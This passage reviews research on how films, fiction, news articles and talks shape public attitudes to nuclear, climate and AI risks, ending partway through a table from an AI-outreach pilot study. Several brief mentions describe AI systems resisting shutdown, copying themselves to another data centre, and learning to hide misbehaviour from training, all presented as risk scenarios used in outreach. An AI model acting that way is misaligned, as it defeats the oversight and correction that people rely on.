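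The Reagan administration used *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, to promote its own policy. The White House communications director complained that the film left out the most important question, how to prevent such a war, and officials then went on television to answer it. *A chance for a propaganda coup?* (Hänni, 2016) describes this as a deliberate and successful campaign. When a film alarms people without proposing a response, others can propose their own, and an AI company could do the same after an alarming documentary.

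### *The Day After Tomorrow* and who buys a ticket

*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) is a disaster film in which global warming shuts down ocean currents and much of the northern hemisphere freezes within days. After its release, Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed 529 American adults, 139 of whom had seen it. Of the viewers, 83% were somewhat or very worried about global warming, compared with 72% of the others.

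People who already worry about the climate are probably more likely to buy a ticket for a film about it, so the film may not have caused the 11-point gap, which would be a large effect for one film. The table shows an invented population in which the film changes nobody's mind.

| Invented population of 10,000 | Already worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,300 | 2,700 |
| Share who see the film | 11% | 6% |
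| Viewers | 803 | 162 |
| Non-viewers | 6,497 | 2,538 |

Of the 965 viewers, 803 (83%) are worried, compared with 6,497 (72%) of the 9,035 non-viewers. A modest difference in who goes to see the film could therefore produce Leiserowitz's whole result. He adjusted for age, politics and similar characteristics, which helps, but two Democrats of the same age may have cared very different amounts about the climate before either saw the film.

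There is evidence of such selection for *The Day After*, even though it was free to watch. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a dissertation, found no effect of seeing the film, but found that people who felt they had more control over political events were more likely to watch it. Comparing viewers with non-viewers only afterwards might have made it seem that the film gave people confidence.

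About a tenth of American adults saw the film, so even if it caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have raised the national figure by only about one point. It may have had more influence through the press, as it generated several times as much news coverage as the UN climate panel's main report of 2001.

Thomas Lowe and colleagues surveyed British cinemagoers before and after the film, which avoided part of the selection problem because everyone surveyed had chosen to see it. Viewers became more concerned about climate change and about unrelated problems such as radioactive waste. Many said they wanted to act but didn't know what to do. However, they became less convinced that climate change would cause extreme events, apparently because they had trouble telling the science from the special effects.

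These viewers came away more worried but thought a disaster was less likely, so the film would have seemed to succeed or backfire depending on which of the two they were asked about. A spectacular film about an AI takeover could also leave viewers more uneasy about AI in general but more inclined to think of a takeover as something that happens in films.

### *An Inconvenient Truth* and the cinemas nearby

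*An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) consists largely of former vice-president Al Gore giving a slide lecture, so it is closer to an argument than to a story. In the first of two studies of the film that Jessica Nolan published in 2010, cinemagoers filled in a questionnaire either just before or just after seeing it. Those who had seen it knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned and more willing to reduce their own emissions.

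In the second study, students watched the film in a laboratory. Their knowledge, concern and willingness to act also rose, but when Nolan checked a month later, that willingness hadn't necessarily led to action. Demand effects, where participants give the answers they think the researcher wants, could explain some of the initial rise.

In a 2011 paper, Grant Jacobsen studied how people's behaviour changed after *An Inconvenient Truth*, using records of carbon offset purchases rather than surveys. A carbon offset is a payment to a project that cuts emissions somewhere else, to make up for one's own. Jacobsen compared the change in purchases in American postcodes within ten miles of one where the film was showing with the change in postcodes further away.

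A simple comparison of the two sets would fail for the reason already given, because cinemas that book a climate documentary tend to be in places where people care about the climate. A simple before-and-after comparison would fail as well, since offsets were becoming more popular everywhere. Jacobsen's method, called difference-in-differences, uses each comparison to correct the other:

relative increase = (near, after ÷ near, before) ÷ (far, after ÷ far, before) − 1

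Suppose offset purchases near the cinemas rose from 100 to 180, and those further away rose from 100 to 120. The growth further away shows what would have happened anyway, so the relative increase is 1.8 ÷ 1.2 − 1 = 0.5, or 50%. These purchase numbers are invented, but 50% is what Jacobsen found for the two months after the film's release. The result would be the same if people near the cinemas had always bought twice as many offsets, because the calculation uses only the growth in each area.

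The method assumes that purchases in both sets of places would have grown at the same rate without the film. Jacobsen checked that they followed similar patterns at other times, which supports the assumption. But people near the cinemas may have paid more attention to that summer's climate news and would have bought more offsets anyway. The estimate also includes the effects of everything that accompanied the film locally, such as newspaper reviews and conversations between neighbours.

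This is probably the best evidence that a film about a global danger can cause people to act, in this case by spending their own money. But very few Americans bought offsets, so a 50% increase was small in absolute terms. Jacobsen also found little evidence that the people who bought because of the film bought again a year later. An offset usually covers a fixed amount of emissions, such as one year's, so anyone who had permanently changed their habits would have needed to buy again.

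A researcher could apply the same method to Roher's documentary, which Americans could see only in cinemas for its first 18 days. They could measure emails to representatives or donations to AI safety groups instead of offsets. But the film sold so few tickets that its effect might be too small in any one place to detect. *Don't Look Up* (2021), a satire about a comet that stands in for climate change, had a far larger audience. But after a brief cinema run, Netflix released it to all its subscribers on one day, so researchers can't compare most viewers by how near they lived to a screening. There doesn't seem to be a study of the film as strong as Jacobsen's.

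### Screenings with an organiser in the room

*The Age of Stupid* (2009) mixes documentary footage with a fictional archivist who looks back from a ruined world in 2055 and wonders why nobody acted. Rachel Howell surveyed British viewers before the film, just after it, and 10 to 14 weeks later. Viewers' concern, motivation and sense that they could do something rose at first, but these increases had faded by the last survey.

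Howell had no comparison group, and her viewers were unusually concerned about climate change to begin with. Many were already trying to cut their emissions. They had less room than the average person to become more concerned, but they might also have been expected to retain the message better. If even their concern fell back within about three months, a film about AI is unlikely to keep casual viewers worried for long without follow-up.

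*Gasland* (2010) is a documentary about fracking, the extraction of gas by breaking rock with high-pressure fluid, and is best remembered for a man setting fire to the water from his kitchen tap. Ion Bogdan Vasi and colleagues (2015) found that the film increased attention to fracking in web searches, social media posts and newspapers. In the states above the Marcellus Shale, a large gas field in the eastern United States, protests against fracking were more likely in places that held screenings, and the protests made a local ban or moratorium more likely.

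Activists may arrange screenings in towns where people are already angry. Vasi and colleagues used the order of events and other information about each place to try to account for this, but they couldn't randomly assign screenings to towns. Some of the apparent effect is probably due to the activists, who would have organised something else if the film hadn't existed.

Campaigners may not need viewers to stay worried for three months if those viewers join a group on the night of the screening. At a local screening, newly worried viewers are in a room with neighbours who feel the same, and someone at the door has a petition. Nuclear freeze campaigners had the same idea in 1983. Overpeck describes a candlelit vigil of more than 500 people in Lawrence, Kansas, where much of *The Day After* is set, and a town hall meeting at which the mayor offered to host disarmament talks between Reagan and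 the Soviet leader.

National surveys are nearly useless for detecting this kind of effect. If *The Day After* had led 20,000 viewers to join a freeze group, it would have been a great success for the movement, but that is only one viewer in 5,000. Adams's second sample of 418 people would most likely have included none of them. The studies that found no change in public opinion are therefore compatible with a useful boost for campaigners, though they aren't evidence of one. Freeze groups also already had a large following, with hundreds of thousands of people marching in New York in June 1982. The Center for Humane Technology is trying something similar with its discussion guide for Roher's film, but AI campaigners have no movement of that size to send people to.

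### Did audiences need to remember Hiroshima?

Trippenbach and colleagues think that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, but they list *The Day After* among films that succeeded in making an issue more salient and mobilising people. This appears to conflict with their advice, because a nuclear war could also end civilisation. They answer that people engage more easily with things they can relate to their own experience. In 1983, millions of people remembered cities being bombed in the Second World War, and schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima. No one has lived through an AI takeover, so Trippenbach and colleagues don't expect a film about one to work the same way.

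One difficulty with explaining the success of *The Day After* is that it mostly didn't succeed. Schofield and Pavelchak's study has been cited as evidence that the film affected public opinion and policy. The study does support an effect on the salience of nuclear war and on what people intended to do, but Fiske's 14 papers are evidence against an effect on policy preferences.

The evidence that memory caused the film's effects is also weak. Most of the bombed cities were in Europe and Asia, while the viewers in these studies were American, and an American aged 40 in 1983 had been a toddler when the war ended. If memory mattered, older viewers should have responded most, yet Fiske reports that the young were especially likely to say they had learned a lot from the film. When she and her colleagues asked Americans to describe a nuclear war, before the film existed, the answers were about twice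 as abstract as they were concrete, with more about "utter destruction" than about burned bodies. Hiroshima hadn't made nuclear war vivid for most of them, and the film helped make it so.

In 1970 Donald Granberg and Norman Faye examined the effects of *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a film about the bombings that are supposed to have given the nuclear movement its advantage. As with *The Day After*, viewers became more anxious and thought more about nuclear war, but their views on nuclear policy didn't change.

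Climate films raised concern even though their audiences had less memory of similar disasters. Nobody had lived through a sudden ice age like the one in *The Day After Tomorrow*. *An Inconvenient Truth* is a weaker example because it came out nine months after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and Gore uses the hurricane in the film. But most viewers knew Katrina from television, much as most viewers in 1983 knew Hiroshima from photographs.

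So a lack of lived memory probably doesn't prevent a film about AI from raising concern for a few weeks. A more serious difference is that people in 1983 already believed nuclear weapons existed and could destroy a city, so *The Day After* only had to make them imagine the danger. A film about advanced AI also has to convince many of its viewers that the danger is real. Gore faced a milder version of that problem, and he spent much of his film presenting graphs.

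AI films have more people left to win over than *The Day After* did, because far fewer Americans want to pause AI development than wanted a nuclear freeze.

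## Do fiction and popular science media shape attitudes to new technologies?

Most people who watch a new film about AI have already seen others. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. It also cites a survey in which 58% of people got information about AI from films, television and social media. One film's effect may fade within months, but decades of similar films could shape what people expect from a technology, especially one they have never used.

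### Cultivation and framing

In the 1970s the communication researcher George Gerbner proposed that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television shows it. He called this process cultivation. The same picture recurs across programmes until it seems normal, so no single programme has to persuade anyone. Television drama contains far more violence than most people's lives, and Gerbner found that heavy viewers gave higher estimates of their own chance of being involved in violence.

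The effect appears to be small. In 2021 Erik Hermann and colleagues pooled five decades of studies and found an average correlation of about 0.1 between how much people watch and how closely their beliefs match what they see. This means that viewing accounts for about 1% of the differences between people in those beliefs. Many researchers now think genre matters as well as viewing time, so they ask about science fiction separately.

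Framing works faster. A communicator frames an issue by emphasising some aspects of it, so that those aspects come to mind when people judge the whole. Dennis Chong and James Druckman describe this with a simple model of attitudes:

attitude = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + v₃w₃ + …

Each v is how good or bad a person considers one aspect of the issue, and each w is the weight that aspect gets. The weights add up to 1. A woman might rate AI's medical uses at +3, its effect on jobs at −2 and the possibility of a takeover at −4. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, her overall attitude is +0.1, or very slightly favourable. After she reads an article about a takeover, her ratings stay the same but the weights become 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so her attitude falls to −0.8.

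Two frames are especially common in news about technology. The "social progress" frame presents a technology as a way to solve problems and improve lives, while the "Pandora's box" frame presents it as something that could get out of control and cause disaster.

Researchers can test framing by randomly assigning people to read different sentences. Most of the evidence on cultivation comes from surveys that compare heavy and light viewers, because researchers can't control how much science fiction children watch over twenty years.

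### Biotechnology and nanotechnology

Television drama tends to present scientists as good people and their work as dangerous. Gerbner found that heavy viewers had more reservations about science, and Anthony Dudo, Dominique Brossard, Dietram Scheufele and others later found much the same. But when Matthew Nisbet, Scheufele and colleagues analysed American survey data in 2002, they found that heavy viewers had both more reservations about science and more faith in its promise. A viewer can evidently hold both attitudes, so a survey with a single question about "support" would miss this.

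Americans who follow the news closely tend to view some new technologies more favourably. John Besley and James Shanahan found this for agricultural biotechnology in 2005. Chul-joo Lee and Scheufele found the same in 2006 for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, using a telephone survey of 706 people. The usual explanation is that the coverage was mostly favourable too. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar result from China, where people who used the media more saw more benefits in AI but not more risks. They suggest government control of the Chinese media may be the reason.

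Public attitudes to a technology can worsen when media coverage turns hostile. British newspapers reported heavily on the risks of genetically modified food in the spring of 1999, and Lynn Frewer and colleagues had data on public attitudes from before, during and after the coverage. People saw more risk while the coverage lasted and less once it had died down. They also came to see fewer benefits, and that change persisted. The study had no comparison group because everyone in Britain was exposed to the same controversy, but the rise and fall of perceived risk fits the timing of the coverage well.

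Nisbet and Robert Goidel found in 2007 that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of therapeutic cloning, even though science fiction stories about cloning usually end badly. Later research with Brossard and Scheufele found a similar link for gene editing. Even frightening stories may make a technology familiar and exciting, or people who already like technology may watch more science fiction.

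In a 2015 experiment, Martina Mara and Markus Appel introduced 75 people to Telenoid, a pale, limbless robot that many people find creepy. Those who first read a science fiction story about it found the robot less eerie than those who read a factual leaflet or nothing. This shows that science fiction can make people more comfortable with a machine, but the story was written to introduce the robot, so the result can't be used to infer the effect of *The Terminator*.

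### Is it enough to explain the science?

Many scientists have assumed that people distrust new technologies because they don't understand them, and that a good explanation would solve the problem. Researchers call this the deficit model. Some people who warn about AI assume the reverse, that anyone who understood the technology would be alarmed.

Both versions assume that knowledge strongly influences attitudes. In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) measured how closely the two are related, using 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts had more favourable attitudes to science, after adjustment for other differences between them, but the correlation was small. It varied little between cultures and rather more between fields of science.

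The result held up in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries. The correlations were similar whether the study used people's scores on science questions or their own ratings of how much they knew.

In a British survey that Geoffrey Evans and John Durant analysed in 1995, people who knew more about science were more favourable to it in general but less favourable to morally contentious work such as research on human embryos. So people who know more about science in general could be either more or less worried about AI. In the surveys described earlier, the experts most worried about catastrophe knew more about AI safety arguments in particular, which is different from knowing how a neural network works.

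Correlations also can't show how explaining a technology would affect people who knew nothing about it. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this experimentally with nanotechnology in 2009, using more than 1,800 Americans, some of whom read balanced information about its risks and benefits. The information didn't make people more favourable overall. Instead, readers with different cultural values moved apart, apparently because each group found support for what it was inclined to think about technology and business.

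In 2011, Druckman and Toby Bolsen reported that arguments about genetically modified food or carbon nanotubes were no more persuasive with scientific evidence than similar arguments without it. Once people had an opinion, they also interpreted new facts to fit it.

Explanations can still be useful, since someone who has never heard why an AI might resist being switched off can hardly worry about it. But people who understand the explanation may not react to it as the communicator did.

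### Eight stories that Britons had heard about AI

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain for *Scary Robots*, a paper published in 2019, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. They showed everyone who had heard of AI eight short scenarios in random order, four based on common hopes about AI and four on the corresponding fears. They asked whether people had come across each scenario in the media or in conversation, how concerned or excited it made them, and how likely they thought it was.

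| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the need for people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Lead us to prefer its company to other people's | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
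| Let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The scenario in the third row is the closest to loss of control. Nearly twice as many people thought it likely as thought it unlikely (16%), and about a fifth expected it to affect them within their lifetime.

Across the eight scenarios, having heard of a scenario correlates strongly with thinking it likely (0.82) but hardly at all with being concerned about it (0.03). This is evidence against the idea that hearing a story often makes people afraid of it, because the best-known scenarios would then be the most worrying.

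Cultivation would produce roughly this pattern, since repetition would make a future seem plausible without making it seem worse. But there are only eight scenarios, and there is a simpler explanation. The best-known scenarios mostly describe modest changes, while the least-known describe extremes, such as living forever. Extreme outcomes would seem less likely however often people had heard of them.

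Brauner and colleagues also found a gap between likelihood and worry. They asked 1,100 Germans to rate a selection of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Perceived risks and benefits together explained 96.4% of the variation in how positively people saw the different developments. How likely people thought each development was had no significant relation to how positively they saw it.

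### Killer robots

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting people's memories of science fiction. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this in a 2018 paper, which they summarise in an article for Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans about such weapons, sometimes using the label "killer robots". They also asked which of several science fiction films and series each person had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions about weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half afterwards.

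Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the label made no difference to support for a ban, though it seemed to affect media coverage of the campaign. A frightening name can therefore help campaigners even if it doesn't increase public support, because journalists are more likely to write about the campaign.

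People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but this is only a correlation. The order of the questions was random, and among the keenest viewers, opposition was stronger when the questions about films came first. Being reminded of the films therefore probably increased opposition in this group. The estimate is less certain because the group was a small part of the sample, and a list of titles is a weak substitute for watching a film.

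### One sentence about the end of humanity

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment, conducted in March 2020 with 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a neutral definition of AI. One group then read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (the social progress frame). A second group read that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity" (the Pandora's box frame). A third group read both statements, and a fourth read neither.

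Bingaman and colleagues also randomly assigned people to see no picture, pictures of Siri and Alexa, pictures of friendly household robots, or pictures of menacing film AIs, including a Terminator. That made sixteen combinations. People then gave their views on developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, which the researchers combined into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

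Average support was 2.59 after the progress sentence and 2.41 after the Pandora's box sentence, a gap of 0.17 standard deviations. People who had read neither averaged 2.50, and neither group's average differed significantly from that. The Pandora's box sentence, which was about the end of humanity, therefore had at most a slight effect. This may be because it was only one sentence, or because respondents had heard the idea before. Bingaman and colleagues also cite nanotechnology research in which frames worked better when they described risks to individuals rather than to society.

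The pictures had no clear effect by themselves but seemed to matter in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw Siri and Alexa with the progress sentence and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film villains with the Pandora's box sentence.

That half-point gap probably overstates the effect. With sixteen groups of about 120 people each, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 0.3 even if the sentences and pictures had no effect. Still, picture and text matched in both the highest and lowest groups, as one would expect if people need the text to interpret the picture.

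Film imagery didn't shift the average participant's attitudes in either of the two experiments, but it may have had some effect on people who already knew the films well, or when a sentence gave the image a clear meaning. This is encouraging for documentary makers who put an explanation next to their pictures. It also casts some doubt on the idea that Hollywood is the main reason people are uneasy about AI.

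### Did viewers' attitudes change over time?

Surveys have linked science fiction to both positive and negative attitudes to AI. Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Lee found in 2017 that Americans with more exposure to science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. For *Artists or art thieves* (2025), Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI image generators. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art and also more likely to believe that the generators would take people's jobs.

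Like the comparison between people who had and hadn't seen *The Day After Tomorrow*, these surveys can't show whether the viewing or the attitudes came first, since people who already find robots exciting or unsettling may choose films about them. Most research on AI attitudes has this weakness. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60% were surveys, while 12.4% were survey experiments. Almost none of the empirical studies dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas.

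A panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, gets closer to an answer. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, went back to the people from the March 2020 experiment six months later and got answers from 1,205 of them. They then estimated how support for AI in the autumn depended on people's habits and attitudes in the spring:

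autumn support = constant + 0.48 × spring support + 0.10 × technology news + 0.02 × science fiction − 0.04 × talking about technology + other factors

Support is again scored from 0 to 4, and each habit from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). Because the equation includes spring support, the other numbers measure differences in later support between people who started at the same level but had different habits. People who followed technology news nearly every day ended up 0.3 points more favourable than those who rarely did. The numbers for science fiction and talking were too small to distinguish from zero.

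This is better evidence than a single survey, but it isn't an experiment. Three questions can't measure people's attitudes in spring perfectly, so the 0.10 may include some of the initial difference between news followers and others. News followers might also have become more positive about AI for another reason, such as using it more at work.

Brewer and colleagues then allowed the habits to affect one another. The table applies their estimates to four kinds of people. Each number is the predicted difference in autumn support between someone who watches science fiction nearly every day and someone who rarely does, if the two are otherwise alike.

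| Effect of daily science fiction on support for AI | Rarely talks about technology | Talks about it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | +0.06 | −0.75 |
| Follows it nearly every day | +0.60 | −0.21 |

On these estimates, science fiction is associated with growing support among people who also read favourable news, and with falling support among people who talk about technology a lot but don't read about it. Perhaps friends who discuss films bring up the frightening ones. But the table shows extreme cases that few people fit, and adding the combinations to the model raised the share of variation it explained only from 48.5% to 49.3%. It would be unwise to plan a campaign around these patterns until another study replicates them. There doesn't seem to be a comparable panel study from after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

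### Picturing robots

Researchers have so far mostly measured how much people worry about AI or support it. Media may have a stronger influence on what people imagine when they worry.

When Brewer and colleagues asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 554 of the 1,936 respondents, or 29%, mentioned robots. In Britain, 25% of the people who described AI for Cave and colleagues did so. Most AI systems have no body, and somebody who pictures one with arms may look for the danger in the wrong place. Cave and colleagues worry that such people will think about gun-toting robots and overlook biased algorithms. The same picture could also make loss of control seem remote, since a program that copies itself to another data centre doesn't look like anything. (Whether film images also make the risk seem silly is a separate complaint, for later.)

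It is hard to say how much of this comes from films, because robots are also real machines and news articles about AI often show them. About one in ten of the American respondents mentioned science fiction, most often the *Terminator* films, but only 14 of the 622 British descriptions did. The two groups were asked different questions, and people may have absorbed an image without remembering its source.

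In the American survey, people who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to describe AI as a Pandora's box. Those who mentioned science fiction were also no less supportive of AI than anyone else. Science fiction seems to have given people examples to cite more than it shaped their opinions. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention the dangers of AI and also more likely to mention its benefits.

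Interviews show more clearly how people use these examples. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None were studying science or engineering, and 45 didn't like science fiction. The researchers asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what they actually expected.

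The students in Vicsek and Pinter's study found bad futures easy to describe. Many named *Terminator*, and others named *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. About a third of the sample used a title as shorthand, including one who answered "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vaguer, with better healthcare and more security but hardly any detail about how people would live. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and attribute it to the shortage of hopeful stories. That is plausible, but disasters may also be easier to describe than good societies, and the study had no comparison group of students who had grown up without dystopian films.

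Few of the students took the films as forecasts, but they tended to think that a milder version of the problem could be real. A student might reject the idea of a war against machines but still expect people to become dependent on them. If viewers of a film about a takeover discount the ending in this way, their answers to a survey question about human extinction could stay the same even though the film has changed what they expect.

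News coverage emphasises different AI risks than fiction does. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyses 47,731 negative effects of AI, which a language model extracted from English-language news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the six categories of effects, risks to society were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. People whose worries about AI come from the news may therefore think of violated rights before they think of an AI trying to destroy humanity.

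## What happens when people are shown material about AI risk?

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns for more public awareness of extinction risks, tested the effect of warnings by showing people real news items and videos. Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys for it, each with 50 American or Dutch adults from the paid survey site Prolific. According to Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, everyone in a survey read or watched the same item and answered the same questions before and after it.

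Three of the items were videos. One was a "last warning" from Elon Musk, one was from PewDiePie, a YouTuber best known for playing video games, and one was a CNN report with Stephen Hawking in the headline. CNBC's article was also about Hawking. Salon asked why society trusts technology bosses with human-level AI, Vox made the case for the danger in 500 words, and a Washington Post opinion piece named human extinction as the worst case. The other three articles were in Dutch. AD reported a former Google executive's warning, and Trouw ran one piece urging readers to think about AI and another asking politicians in The Hague for a more ambitious digital agenda. The Salon, Vox, Washington Post and Trouw headlines don't name a speaker.

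Participants listed the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century, both before and after being shown the item. Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they added AI to the list or moved it up. Between 26% and 64% did so, depending on the item, and the average was 40%. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within the century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

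The 40% is less impressive than it sounds, because most of these people didn't add AI to their list or move it up even though they had just read or watched something about its dangers. The study also counted anyone who moved AI down as "no effect". If people answer carelessly, some will list AI only the second time, and the study would count them as more aware. It had no comparison group to show how often that happens. Some participants may also have raised the figure by giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

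### Which item worked best?

With only 50 people per item, each percentage has a wide margin of error. The usual 95% interval for a share p among n people is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For the most effective item, this gives 0.64 ± 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 50), or 64% ± 13 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 51% to 77%. For the least effective item, the interval is about 14% to 38%.

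These two intervals don't overlap, so the best item probably affected more people than the worst. If every item had a true rate of 40%, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 21 points between the highest and lowest of the ten results, and here the gap was 38. The order of the items in between is mostly guesswork, because two items near 40% would have to differ by about 19 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, or by about 31 points if the pair was picked out after comparing all ten. Each item also had its own group of participants, and the groups may have differed in ways that affected the result.

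The CNN video did especially well. In the comments on the summary, Geoffrey Miller suggested that Hawking's reputation as a genius might be the reason. Jakub Kraus disagreed, since the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking and had unremarkable results. He thought the video's success might be due to the smooth delivery of James Barrat, the documentary maker who wrote *Our Final Invention*, who is interviewed from 1:20 to the end. If Kraus is right, this is some evidence that storytellers make good messengers. But the CNN and CNBC items differed in form as well as in speaker, and only 50 people saw each.

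The videos raised people's estimates of the chance of extinction by 4.8 points more than the articles did, a statistically significant difference. But there were only three videos, all in English, while three of the seven articles were in Dutch, so the comparison can't separate the effect of video from the effects of these particular speakers and audiences.

### Trusted outlets

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the study with 350 Americans and seven new items, again with 50 people per item. This time participants also rated their concern from 0 to 10 and said whether they trusted the outlet.

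| Item | Added AI to the list or moved it up | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk (points) | Rise in average concern (0–10) | Had some trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 | over 80% |
| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 | over 80% |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 | over 80% |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 | over 80% |
| Time, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 52% | about 4 | 1.3 | over 80% |
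| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 | 55% |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 | 62% |

The Observatory suggests that items from trusted outlets are more effective. The first and third columns of results fit this, but the second doesn't, because the Fox News video raised people's estimates about as much as the item from The Economist. The two Time articles had the same outlet and the same effect on concern, yet one raised estimates by 11 points and the other by about 4. (Barten, who co-wrote the less effective one, runs the Observatory, so at least the study didn't flatter its sponsor.)

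Fox News was also the only low-trust outlet, so anything else unusual about its two items could explain their results. Peter Wildeford warned in the comments on Otto's summary that Prolific's participants are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The ranking might be reversed among regular Fox viewers.

Longer articles tended to raise awareness more, and so did longer videos, though less clearly. The pattern is loose. Two of the Observatory's examples, the Washington Post and Salon articles from the first study, were about equally long, but the Post's had a much smaller effect.

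### An evening with Nate Soares

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed attendees before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

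The two sets of answers could be matched for 89 people. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% beforehand to 56.9% afterwards. The change varied with how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Previous familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
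|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The abstract gives the median after the event as 70%, up from 50%. That 20-point rise is mostly a product of the answer format, and the average rose by only about 6 points. People picked one of seven ranges instead of giving an exact number, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so "40–60%" became 50 and "60–80%" became 70.

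When 89 answers are ranked from lowest to highest, the median is the 45th. Suppose that before the event 44 people had picked a range above 60% and the 45th answer was in the 40–60% range. The median would be 50, the midpoint of that range. If one person then moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, the median would rise to 70, even though the other 88 answers had not changed. In the actual survey, 29 people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed where they were. The average is a better guide, but the ranges distort it too, because a move from 59% to 61% counts as a 20-point rise while one from 41% to 59% doesn't register.

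More people became confident in their estimates than lost confidence. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was already 93% and rose to 96%. The share who agreed strongly had more room to rise, and went from 73% to 85%.

The study had no comparison group. The two surveys were only about an hour apart, so other news is unlikely to explain the changes, but a demand effect, in which people give the answers they think are wanted, is plausible. Anonymity reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The matched group also excludes 40 people who answered only the first survey, some of whom may have left early because the talk didn't convince them.

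Soares wrote the book with Yudkowsky, gave the talk and co-wrote the study of its effect, so he had a stake in the result. He and Kestin list most of these limitations themselves.

The pattern by familiarity is the most interesting result, because we would expect it if the arguments were new to some people and old to others. But newcomers may also defer more readily to a confident speaker. People also rated their previous familiarity only after the event, so someone who had just heard several surprising arguments might have decided that they had known only "a little". That would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were. Only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, which is far too few to show that experts become less worried.

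### Four short texts

*Effective AI Outreach* reports a small pilot study in which Wilson randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four texts. The first reported that many experts are worried. The second explained instrumental convergence and how AI systems can take their goals too literally. The third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, but cannot tell honest candidates from manipulative ones. The fourth told a story in which AI companies keep training away visible misbehaviour until the systems learn to hide it, and people slowly lose control.

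Afterwards, readers reported how the text had affected their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation. Wilson scored the answers from −1 (less) to 3 (much more), with 0 meaning no change.

| Text | Average time on the survey | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts are worried | 1:37 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Literal goals | 3:05 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
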